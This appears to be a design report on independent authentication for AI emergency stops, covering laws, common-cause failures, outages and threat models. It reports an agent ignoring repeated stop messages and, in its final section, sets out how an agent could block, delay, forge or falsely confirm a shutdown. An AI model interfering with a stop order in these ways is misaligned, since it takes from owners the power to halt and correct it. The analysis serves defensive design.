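# Independent Authentication for AI Emergency Shutdown Controls

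## What an emergency stop for an AI system is, and why it needs its own authentication

An emergency stop for an AI system is a control that halts the system immediately, outside its normal shutdown procedure. Politicians and journalists mostly call it a "kill switch". A normal shutdown lets running tasks finish, saves their results and closes connections. An emergency stop skips most of these steps because someone has decided that any delay may do harm. Factories have long had such controls, usually as a red button on the machine. AI systems came to need them once developers began to build agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a browser, a payment system or a command line. Agents carry out long chains of actions with little human review of each one.

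The red stop button on a factory press needs no password. Only people beside the press can push it, and they are the ones the press can injure, so the builder can safely let any of them use it. The stop for an AI system is usually a message sent over a network. Without authentication, which checks who the sender is, any person or program that can send that message can halt the system from anywhere. But authentication can also fail, and it may fail at the same time as the system that someone is trying to stop.

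### A running example

A company might run many AI agents on a cluster, a group of machines it rents from a cloud provider. The agents answer customers, issue small refunds, order stock and edit the company's own software. An orchestrator, a program that splits work into tasks, assigns each task to an agent, which may start sub-agents to handle parts of it. A scheduled job checks every few minutes for crashed agents and restarts them. The cluster also holds a queue of waiting tasks and the passwords and access keys that the agents use to log in to the payment system and other services. All of this is the runtime, meaning the software and machines on which the AI system runs, including its tools, queues and stored credentials. Any automated party inside the runtime, including the scheduled job, is a runtime actor.

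The chief operating officer and her deputy are the fleet's owners because they have the final say on whether it runs at all. A finance manager, who receives a prompt to allow or refuse each payment above $5,000 that an agent prepares, is an approver. He can permit particular actions but can't decide whether the system runs. Approvers deal with the agents all day, while owners hardly ever do.

All staff log in through one identity provider, a service that checks a person's password and phone once and then supplies proof of that login to every other application. The stop button is on the agents' dashboard, a web page that runs on the same cluster as the agents. Activation means triggering the stop, and recovery means clearing it so the agents can run again. These are separate powers with different risks, since a mistaken activation may lose the company an afternoon's work, while a mistaken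 recovery reconnects faulty or hijacked agents to the payment system.

To stop the agents, the chief operating officer opens the dashboard on her laptop. It redirects her to the identity provider, which checks her password and sends a prompt to her phone. When she confirms, her browser receives a session, which is a temporary proof of login that it attaches to every later request. She then presses the stop button. The dashboard checks her account against a table of permissions and puts a stop message on the queue. The orchestrator reads the message and ends the agents' processes. The stop path is everything the stop order depends on, from her login to the component that halts the system. Here it includes her laptop and phone, the office network, the identity provider, the dashboard, the permissions table, the queue and the orchestrator.

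The last four of those run inside the runtime. If the orchestrator has gone wrong, she is relying on it to carry out an order against itself. Even if every part works, the scheduled job will detect a few minutes later that the agents are down and restart them, though no owner ordered it.

### Authentication, authorization and the two demands on a stop

Authentication checks who a person or program is, while authorization checks whether they may do a particular thing. When the finance manager logs in, authentication succeeds because he is who he claims to be. If he then presses the stop button, the authorization check should refuse him. Programs go through the same two checks. Even if the orchestrator presents a genuine key, the system must still check whether the holder of that key may halt or restart the fleet.

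The two checks fail in different ways. If the permissions table lists every manager in the company as able to stop the agents, a better login will not help, because the list itself is wrong. If the list is correct but a thief has copied the chief operating officer's session from her laptop, or an agent is working in a browser where she is still logged in, the dashboard wrongly attributes the thief's or agent's request to her and allows it. The remedy for this second failure is a login that a thief or an agent cannot reuse. One candidate is an owner session, a short authenticated login, held by an owner, that carries the right to stop or restart the system.

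An emergency stop must work when an owner needs it, and the wrong party must not be able to use it. Engineers who design industrial safety systems call it a "failure on demand" when a stop doesn't work when needed, and a "spurious trip" when it causes an unwanted halt. The harm from a spurious trip depends on what the system was doing. Pausing refunds annoys customers, while pausing software that checks prescriptions could injure someone. An attacker who gains control of a stop button can easily close a business down without damaging anything.

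Measures that protect an emergency stop from misuse tend to make it harder to use in an emergency. A hardware key or a second signature makes misuse harder, but the owner may not have it at hand when the stop is needed. Removing these checks makes the stop quick and easy for everyone, including intruders. Designers can reduce this conflict by requiring lighter checks to halt the system than to restart it, but this works only where an unneeded halt is less harmful than a missed one.

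The company's everyday login meets neither demand well. It is designed to give hundreds of staff easy access to dozens of applications. Its sessions may last a working day, its help desk can reset accounts, and some of the agents may hold their own sessions to do their work. When it fails, it locks out everybody at once, including the owners. The stop therefore needs its own authentication, and the same weaknesses lead to two stricter design rules. The stop must not depend on the infrastructure it stops, and runtime actors and approvers should have no power to trigger the full stop or restart the system. Both rules have drawbacks. A separate stop path costs money, and equipment that nobody uses decays unnoticed. If software cannot trigger the stop, the system may keep running until someone wakes up to stop it.

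### Three meanings of "out-of-band"

Much of the discussion of separate stop paths relies on the term "out-of-band", which describes a channel separate from the one that the monitored or stopped system uses, as opposed to "in-band". Three groups of specialists use "out-of-band" to mean three different things.

For people who design logins, it refers to a second device, such as a phone, that communicates with the login service over a different channel from the one the user is logging in on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses it this way in its digital identity guideline SP 800-63B-4 (2025). The prompt on the chief operating officer's phone works this way.

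Network administrators can use a management network to inspect a machine, restart it or cut its power after the main network or the operating system has failed. This network has its own connections, which often lead to a small separate processor in each server. When a company rents its machines, the cloud provider normally runs the management network and gives the company a control console on the internet. Logging in to that console may depend on the company's own identity provider.

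Incident responders, the people who deal with break-ins and breakdowns, want a separate way to talk to one another, such as a list of phone numbers on paper or a chat service that shares no accounts with the company's usual one. Otherwise, an intruder who can read the company's email can also read the plan for removing them.

The running example is out-of-band only in the login sense. The owner confirms her identity on a separate device, but her order then travels through the dashboard and the queue like any other traffic. A vendor could truthfully advertise this as "out-of-band confirmation". The reverse also occurs, when a management network can cut the power to every machine over a separate route but admits anyone who has an administrator's everyday password.

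### What governments ask for

The most specific official text of 2026 is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not passed. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, during an internal test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

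The text that Lieu's office published, a print dated 13 July, would have the Department of Homeland Security write a rule within 90 days of enactment. Under that rule a covered company would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference, which is the model's processing of requests;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department has identified as a risk;
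- shut the technology down.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also lists throttling (slowing a system down) among the required capabilities. In the printed bill, throttling is one of a set of graduated measures that the department must consider requiring. The department must also consider the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

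A system is covered only if the computing power used to develop it has a market price above $100 million, and its developer offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company in the running example would almost certainly not be covered, but the supplier of its language model might be. If that supplier stopped inference, the example company's agents would lose their model, but the orchestrator, the queue and the stored access keys would keep working. The company would therefore still need a stop of its own.

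Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order a company to use these capabilities. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, and the action must be proportionate to it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out the order itself, without giving the department direct access to its servers. The company must act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force after it asks. A company that defies an order faces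 a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The definition of a covered incident includes "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a covered system, except during structured testing. The interference does not have to cause damage or come from the AI system, so an employee who blocked the order would also trigger the provision. Another clause, on loss of control, also sets no damage threshold and applies when a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A third covers unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Neighbouring clauses cover a system that conceals its capabilities or actions from a shutdown mechanism, or subverts one.

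Applying the word "lawful" requires someone to tell a genuine instruction from a forged one, and the bill has no provision for that. An order would pass from the Secretary to the company, then from someone in the company to the machines, and the bill doesn't require authentication at either step. The first step is probably less of a worry, because a company that received an urgent message in the Secretary's name could phone the department before acting, and the daily penalties apply only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The bill leaves the second step entirely to the company and doesn't limit what the shutdown capability may depend on. A company whose only stop button was on a dashboard inside the runtime, behind the ordinary staff login, could argue that it maintained "a technical capability" under the bill. The compliance audit takes place after the company has confirmed that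 it carried out an order, and no clause requires a rehearsal beforehand. The department could fill some of these gaps in its rule. It would also have to publish shutdown standards within 180 days, but those would be voluntary.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027, when it would otherwise lapse. A Senate proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would leave activation to the companies instead of the government. Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track it on 16 September, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul objected to the cost of a broad mandate, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

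The European Union already has a stop requirement in law, though companies do not yet have to meet it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants or scoring credit, to design them so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed on amendments, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, that postpone it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. The agents in the example, which issue refunds and order stock, would not normally count as high-risk unless the company also used them to sort job applications.

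Article 14 has no rule on how the stop button identifies the person pressing it. Article 26 comes closer by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but assigning someone authority does not authenticate them to the system. Article 15 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use by exploiting its vulnerabilities. A lawyer could stretch that to cover a forged stop order, but it would be harder to include an agent inside the runtime, which is hardly a third party. Article 15 also names backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, but it does not require the stop button to keep working if the rest of the system fails.

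The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has given more detailed practical advice, though it is not binding. It told British organisations to decide, before deploying an agentic system, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The advice lists approving access and stopping the system as separate jobs, but does not require different people to do them. It is a shorter version of joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), which recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is one edition of the joint guidance, which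 NCSC New Zealand dates to 1 May.

The NCSC followed this with interim advice on 20 August. CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, a short news item, reports that a government-backed assessment in July had found 19 instances, across 10 evaluation runs, of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. The most serious was a failed attack on an open-source software project. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advised that organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by cutting the agents' network access and their connection to the model, and that named people should be responsible for the agents' operation. The NCSC also warned that agents can discover weaknesses in the controls around them. It included access keys and authenticated sessions in the damage an agent could do,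 and by that reasoning an agent with access to an owner's open session can also reach the stop button.

The NCSC also advised organisations to separate agent execution, supporting infrastructure and inference services where possible. In the running example, that would mean moving the dashboard and the queue off the machines that run the agents. This is the closest any official document of 2026 comes to a rule about what an emergency stop may depend on, but it is evidently meant to limit how far an agent can reach, and "where possible" leaves the decision to the operator. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the advice does not cover how an organisation should authenticate the order to halt. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

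California's emergency stop is still a proposal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, giving a state agency until 16 November to report on the feasibility and likely effect of several changes to the law. One would require a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and have an independent verification organisation check on an ongoing basis that the switch works. The order puts no duty on companies and contains nothing on authentication. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted that the order revived an idea from SB 1047, a bill with a full-shutdown requirement that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The proposed ongoing verification still improves on the House bill, under which the audit comes after the emergency. The agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish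 the criteria by which verification organisations can apply.

The agency's report recommends that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). State officials would step in when a company refused to contain a system itself (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The proposal includes a rule for when a stop should end, which the House bill lacks, but none of these accounts mentions how a company would check that an order to stop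 or restart was genuine.

The recommendations have no legal force. From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills to enact them, but by then Newsom will have only weeks left in office. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language news report, adds that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, intends to work with the legislature on them. According to the report, the agency also wants companies to plan their shutdowns with their cloud providers, and wants independent bodies to test regularly that a model cannot resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Involving the cloud provider would matter a good deal in the running example, because only the provider can switch off the machines without going through the dashboard, the queue or the orchestrator. It could not help with a model already running on independent servers elsewhere,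 which the agency concedes is a hard case.

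## How shared infrastructure makes a stop fail when it is needed

A stop can fail without anyone trying to defeat it. The fault that makes an owner want to stop an AI system may already have broken the login page, the network or the machine that would carry out the order. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several parts that their designers expected to back each other up. Deliberate interference by the AI system would make matters worse, but the case for an independent stop path holds even if every failure is an accident.

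### The chance of failure in an emergency

Suppose the company with the agent fleet tests its stop button every morning on a few spare agents. In 1,000 mornings the button fails once, and the operations team reports that it is 99.9% reliable. That figure covers only mornings when nothing else was wrong. The chief operating officer needs to know how often the button fails when something else is wrong, because that is when she will press it.

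Suppose also that 30% of the emergencies in which she would want to stop the agents disable the identity provider, the login service that she shares with the rest of the staff. The chance that the stop fails is then

P(F | E) = s + (1 − s) × p

Here P(F | E) is the probability of a failed stop (F) given an emergency (E), s is the share of emergencies that disable the login service, and p is the chance that the stop fails for some other reason while the login service is working. With s = 0.3 and p = 0.001, P(F | E) is 0.3007, or about 300 times the failure rate in the morning tests. Making everything except the login ten times more reliable would only lower the probability from 30.07% to 30.01%. Moving the stop to a login service that only 3% of emergencies disable would lower it to about 3.1%.

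The 30% is invented, and the argument depends heavily on it. If emergencies were unrelated to login failures, s would be no higher than the login service's ordinary downtime, and the company could reasonably leave its button where it is. But there are good reasons to expect them to be related. The agents in the example edit the company's own software, so one bad edit could break both the payment rules and the login page. A runaway fleet can also flood services that people use. An infrastructure failure can cause the emergency too. If a shared database fails, the agents can start acting on missing data while the dashboard can't authorize the owner to stop them, because its permissions table is in the same database.

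### Two paths that share a part

The obvious remedy is a second stop path. If each path fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). The beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s, corrects this figure for shared causes:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Q is the chance that a path fails when someone uses it, which the model assumes is the same for both paths. Beta (β) is the fraction of those failures that come from a shared cause and disable both paths at once. So βQ is the chance of a shared failure, and (1 − β)Q is the chance that one path fails from a cause of its own. The formula squares (1 − β)Q because, without a shared cause, both paths would have to fail separately.

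With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared term is 0.001 and the squared term is 0.000081. The total is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the figure for independent paths, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the shared term. Adding a third path of the same kind would lower the total only to 0.10%, because the shared cause would disable that path too. Halving β instead would lower it to about 0.06%.

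β is difficult to estimate. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, includes a method that scores factors such as physical separation, differences in design and staff training. Its basic values for a pair of channels run from 0.5% to 10%. Those values suit industrial hardware, where wear and manufacturing faults cause many failures at different times. Two copies of the same program usually contain the same bugs, so β for software faults can be close to 1. An estimate from ordinary operating records will also be too low if emergencies put special strain on the shared part. In the example, two stop paths that both begin at the identity provider would fail together in at least 30% of emergencies, whatever β had been in ordinary operation.

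Backups that look separate on a diagram often share infrastructure. In September 2025, an outage halted flights at the two main Dallas airports for about five hours. According to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*, an American Airlines executive said two cut fibre-optic cables had affected both the primary and the secondary data path. The Federal Aviation Administration said a contractor had failed to make sure the backups worked.

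Microsoft's email outage of 12 November 2026 shows a kind of dependence that the beta-factor model leaves out. Microsoft runs two gateway systems for its 365 services, which it describes as "independent and heterogeneous", so that one can take over from the other. About 15 hours before the outage, its Teams service switched from the alternative gateway to the primary one as part of normal operations (ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026). Nearly 14% of the primary gateway's server capacity was already out of service. The extra load exposed a software bug that had gone unnoticed since July, and as servers stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic system sent their work to the remaining ones. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Email users waited almost 24 hours for service to recover, partly because the normal tools for undoing a change could not quickly remove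 one that was months old (IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*). The beta-factor model treats shared failures as a fixed fraction of all failures, but in this outage each failure made the next more likely, and the switch between the two gateways helped start the sequence.

### Tracing a stop path

Before a company can estimate any of these numbers, it has to know what its stop path contains. To find out, someone traces each step from the owner using the laptop to the component that halts the agents, listing what each step needs in order to work and what each of those items needs in turn. They then mark which items the agents also use. It also helps to note whether the agents could keep working if an item failed, since a failure that halts the agents by itself leaves the owner with little to stop.

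The table applies this to the running example, with some plausible details added for the less visible parts.

| Part of the stop path | In the running example | Do the agents use it? | Can the agents keep working if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | The identity provider and the prompt to the owner's phone | Some use the identity provider | Yes, while their existing sessions last |
| Name lookup | The company's DNS server, which turns the dashboard's name into a numerical address | Yes | For a while, with addresses they have already looked up |
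| Network | The office network, then the cluster's internet connection | Only the cluster's connection | Yes if the office network fails; otherwise only on tasks inside the cluster |
| Certificates | The file that proves the dashboard's identity to a browser; a job on the cluster renews it | They rely on the same renewal job | Yes, until their own certificates expire |
| Secrets store | The store of passwords and keys, including the dashboard's key to the queue | Yes | Yes, with keys they have already read |
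| Dashboard | A web page and a permissions table on the cluster | They run on the same machines | Yes |
| Enforcement point | The queue and the orchestrator | Yes | Yes, on tasks they have already started |

The agents share every row at least in part, and there is no row in which a failure would reliably halt them. An expired certificate or a full queue would be enough to block the owner while refunds and stock orders carried on. The company could add a second path through the cloud provider's control console, but if the chief operating officer logs in to the console through the same identity provider, the top row still applies to both paths. (Some products send the stop order to a web address on the customer's own server, which adds that server to the list.)

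People and documents belong on the list as well. The chief operating officer's deputy can't help if the only way to reach him is the company chat service and it is down. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, publishes a page of advice for companies that run AI agents, *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*. It describes storing emergency instructions on the infrastructure they are supposed to work around as both the most common and the most dangerous failure. It recommends keeping them somewhere independent of the agents, with offline copies for on-call staff. The page is mainly about continuing the business by hand after agents fail, but instructions for stopping agents are also useless if nobody can open them.

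### Outages in which operators lost their tools

Public outages have exposed shared dependencies at several large companies. On 4 October 2021, a Facebook maintenance command meant to measure spare capacity on the network joining its data centres cut every connection in it. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers were still working, but their software withdrew them from the internet because they could no longer reach the data centres. Many of the engineers' repair tools depended on DNS and failed too. Facebook (2021) reported the next day that "our primary and out-of-band network access was down". It evidently had a separate management route, but did not explain why that route also failed. It had to send engineers to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them further. Its services were unavailable for more than seven hours, according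 to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes.

Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, had no such route. On 8 July 2022, an upgrade error flooded its core network with routing data and crashed the routers within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage lasted 26 hours. Rogers ran its management network over the core network that had failed, so remote staff could not reach the equipment to inspect it. Staff also relied on Rogers phones and internet connections, so the company had to send them competitors' SIM cards before they could talk to each other properly. Finding the cause took about 14 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review that Canada's telecoms regulator published.

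The review also describes a mistake much like trusting the morning tests of the stop button. Rogers had rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk. After the earlier phases went well, its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth phase to low, so that phase no longer required laboratory testing or senior approval. The earlier successes were weak evidence about the sixth phase, in which staff deleted the filter that had been preventing the flood.

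These two cases are weaker evidence about AI stops than they appear, because agents that depend on a network lose most of their ability to do harm when the whole network goes down. A failure that locks out only the owner while the agents keep running is more worrying.

AWS came close to that on the night of 19 October 2025. It runs several copies of the program that updates its DNS records, in separate locations, so that one can fail safely. One copy was running late and applied an old set of addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Another copy then deleted that set during a routine clean-up, which left the database with no address. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) states that rented servers already running in the affected region, northern Virginia, remained healthy throughout.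 But for about an hour and a half, many customers had trouble signing in to the control console, and those who used AWS's own staff-login service in that region could not sign in with it. Some customers in other regions also had trouble, including those using the root credential, the most powerful login an account has.

A company like the one in the example could have had agents running normally on those servers while its owners were unable to log in to switch them off. Even logging in might not have been enough. AWS manages each physical machine under a short lease, and a machine whose lease had lapsed needed a new one before the servers on it could change state. Leases lapsed gradually during the first two and a half hours, and AWS did not finish restoring them until 5:28 a.m. It reported failed launches and did not mention failed shutdowns, but based on its description of the lease system,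 some shutdown orders could have been delayed too.

Customers could not easily ask for help because the AWS support centre, after switching to another region as planned, blocked legitimate users. A subsystem was giving it wrong information about their accounts. The support centre was designed to bypass that subsystem if it failed to respond, but not if it returned wrong information. A stop path with a backup login has the same weakness if the backup starts only when the main login service does not respond, because a service that wrongly returns "access denied" will not trigger it.

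On 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, locked customers out of its dashboard unless they were already logged in. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traced the outage to an oversized file that crashed the company's traffic-handling software. The disruption ran from 11:20 to 17:06 UTC, with most traffic back by 14:30. The dashboard was mostly working, but its login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had failed. After the fix, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard, making it slow and less available for another 50 minutes. An emergency at the example company might similarly overload the agents' dashboard if every worried manager opened it at the same time as the chief operating officer.

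Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), reports that security systems also kept the company's own staff from the tools they needed, both in November and during a 25-minute outage on 5 December.

The nearest case at an AI company is OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024, which lasted from 3:16 to 7:38 in the afternoon, Pacific time. A new monitoring service overwhelmed the control plane of Kubernetes, the software that starts, places and stops programs across a cluster (OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024)). Engineers needed the control plane to remove the monitoring service, but the overload kept them out of it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024), a blog post about system failures, compares this with Facebook's loss of its repair tools three years earlier. Many operators would also use that control plane to stop a fleet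 of agents. A fleet that created sub-agents without limit could overload it as the monitoring service did, and operators could then not use it to stop the fleet.

These outages show that well-funded engineering teams repeatedly overlooked a shared part until it failed. They don't provide a value for s, because companies publish long accounts of their worst outages, while outages in which the repair tools worked attract little attention.

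### A stop message in the agent's own chat

The best-known case of an AI agent ignoring a stop order happened without an outage. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI division, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through a messaging app. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting emails in bulk. Yue posted a screenshot of the exchange, which Willison (2026) describes. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" a minute later, then "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it, and later told the agent that she couldn't stop it until she had killed all the processes on the machine (IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to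 Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026)).

According to Yue, her large inbox triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit the amount of text the model can handle, and her instruction to wait was lost in the process. That explains the deletions but not the agent's failure to obey her later messages. The screenshot does not show whether the model received those messages and carried on or whether they were queued until it finished. Either way, they were only text in a conversation, and no separate component could detect the word "stop" and end the program. The instruction to wait and the order to stop both depended on the model processing its chat correctly, so once the instruction had failed, the order was likely to fail too.

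The stop that worked went through a keyboard and the computer's operating system, and the main authentication was physical presence in the room. The chief operating officer would not have that option with a rented cluster in another city. The case rests on Yue's own account and screenshot and concerns one user's inbox, so it is weak evidence of how often agents ignore such messages.

### Independence rules in industrial safety

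Chemical plants and nuclear reactors have had rules about this for decades. IEC 61508 requires designers to keep the safety system separate from and independent of the ordinary control system, or else to build the control system to safety standards too. IEC 61511 applies this approach to process plants such as refineries, and its rule about individual devices fits AI stops well. If a device's failure would create the need for a shutdown, the shutdown must not rely on that device unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. For example, if the valve that the ordinary controls use to fill a tank can stick open and make the tank overflow, the emergency shutdown needs a second valve. The orchestrator in the running example is like the first valve, since its failure could cause the emergency and would also block the stop.

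The US nuclear rule followed the failure of two circuit breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey. On 25 February 1983, both breakers received an automatic signal to shut down a reactor. Opening either one would have been enough, but neither opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand within half a minute. The manual command went to the same two breakers, but it also powered a second release mechanism in each, and that mechanism worked.

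The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted 10 CFR 50.62 the following year. It requires extra equipment in case a reactor fails to shut down on demand. This equipment must be independent of the normal shutdown system and diverse, meaning that it works in a different way. In pressurised water reactors, it must start the emergency water supply and stop the turbine. The rule also requires a second shutdown system in some makers' designs, but not in Westinghouse's. Independence is required only from the sensors' output to the device that finally acts, so even in a reactor the extra equipment may share sensors with the normal shutdown system.

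### How much independence is enough

Full independence is expensive, and nobody achieves it. A company with a separate network, login service and control panel must buy and maintain them and train people to use them, for a system it hopes never to need. According to Xona Partners, the shared core that made the Rogers outage so large was a common design choice that balances cost against performance. The company must also secure every additional way in. Facebook concluded that the physical security that slowed its engineers was still worth having, because it protects the company every day and such outages are rare. Some sharing always remains, if only because the same few people operate both systems. Cloudflare called some of its plan's goals "evergreen" because each new piece of software can bring new circular dependencies.

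A backup can fail even when it is separate from the main system. Cloudflare hosts its public status page on another company's infrastructure, and the page does not depend on Cloudflare's own systems. It still went down during the November outage. Cloudflare's CEO, Matthew Prince, says this was a coincidence, but it led some engineers to suspect an attack.

These objections are sound against a demand for total independence, but an operator can still rank the shared parts by how much harm the sharing does. The most dangerous parts are likely to fail in the emergencies that call for a stop, and their failure leaves the agents running. At the example company, the orchestrator and the queue are the most dangerous, followed by the dashboard and the permissions table, then the identity provider. The office network matters much less, because the chief operating officer can use her phone's mobile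 connection. The cluster's electricity supply hardly matters, because the agents stop if it fails. IEC 61511 permits the same judgement when it allows a shared device after an analysis.

Stopping AI agents also requires far less than repairing a network. Engineers at Rogers and Facebook needed logs, diagnostic tools and detailed access to thousands of machines. An owner who wants to halt the agents only has to prove her identity and send one order, even if she doesn't know what went wrong. A small separate path can be enough for that, and it has fewer parts that could be shared with other systems.

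Cloudflare's own repairs were selective in this way. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. After the outages, Cloudflare audited the tools that staff need to see, debug and change its systems, and built backup authorization routes for 18 key services. On 7 April 2026 it ran a drill with more than 200 staff. Cloudflare says the whole programme, which also changed how it releases new settings, would have prevented both outages. A drill is weaker evidence than a real failure because the organisers decide in advance what will break.

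Drills are still the best way to find the shared parts that a list has missed. AWS recommends talking through the emergency instructions every three months and, twice a year, carrying them out in full away from live systems. A useful drill for the example company would be to cut off a test fleet's identity provider and DNS server without telling the owners which parts are down, and then ask them to stop the agents.

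## How the system being stopped could interfere with the order

A drill of that kind tests the stop path against accidental failures. A person or system trying to keep the agents running can disable one path and then look for the other. It can also avoid interfering during drills, so the failure rate measured in them is weak evidence of how often a stop would fail against deliberate interference.

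Interference with a shutdown order could start inside the runtime in several ways. An agent might interfere on its own because a halt would keep it from finishing its task. It might also follow an injected instruction, which is text that an outsider plants in an email or web page for an agent to read and treat as a command. Or an intruder might take over the orchestrator and use it to interfere.

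### Blocking, delaying, forging and false reporting

Blocking is the simplest kind of interference. A hijacked orchestrator could discard the stop message, or an agent that can edit the permissions table could remove the chief operating officer's name from it. The company then loses availability, which in security means that a service is there when an authorised person needs it. The remedy is a component outside the runtime that can halt the agents without their cooperation, for example by cutting the cluster's network connection. Designers can also give the agents a short-lived permit to run that someone outside must keep renewing. Blocking messages would then stop the agents, because the renewals would not reach them.

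An agent can delay the stop order, without altering it, by filling the queue with thousands of small tasks that must be processed first. If the fleet is wrongly issuing forty $50 refunds a minute, a ten-minute delay costs $20,000, and afterwards every part will appear to have worked. Stop orders therefore need their own channel and a deadline. If the halt is not confirmed within, say, thirty seconds, a component outside the runtime should cut the agents off.

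Any runtime actor that can write to the queue can forge an order in the owner's name. Forgery undermines authenticity, the assurance that an order came from the person it names. A forged recovery order is worse than a forged stop because it puts halted agents back to work. If orders carry no date or serial number, an actor can also resend a copy of an old, genuine order. Signing each order with a key that no runtime actor can use prevents forgery, because the receiving component can check the signature mathematically.

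The orchestrator could also list every agent as "stopped" on the dashboard while some keep running. The confirmation then loses its integrity, so the owner can no longer trust it to be accurate. This may be the worst of the four, because an owner who believes the agents have stopped won't try another way to stop them. She needs evidence from a place the runtime cannot write to, such as the cloud provider's record of running machines or the payment company's log of incoming requests.

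### Anderson's reference monitor

James P. Anderson addressed a version of this problem in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of those people could write their own programs, so Anderson had to assume that hostile code was already running on the machine. A company whose agents write and run software should assume the same.

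Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks each attempt by a program to use a file or device against a list of what that program may do. It must always be invoked, so that no program can bypass it. It must be tamper-proof. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the first two conditions.

The dashboard button in the running example fails all three:

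- **Always invoked.** The orchestrator learns of a stop only when it reads the queue. An agent that has already read the payment system's key can go on paying refunds without consulting anything, and the scheduled job restarts crashed agents without checking whether an owner halted them.
- **Tamper-proof.** The dashboard, the permissions table and the queue run on the same machines as agents whose job includes editing the company's software.
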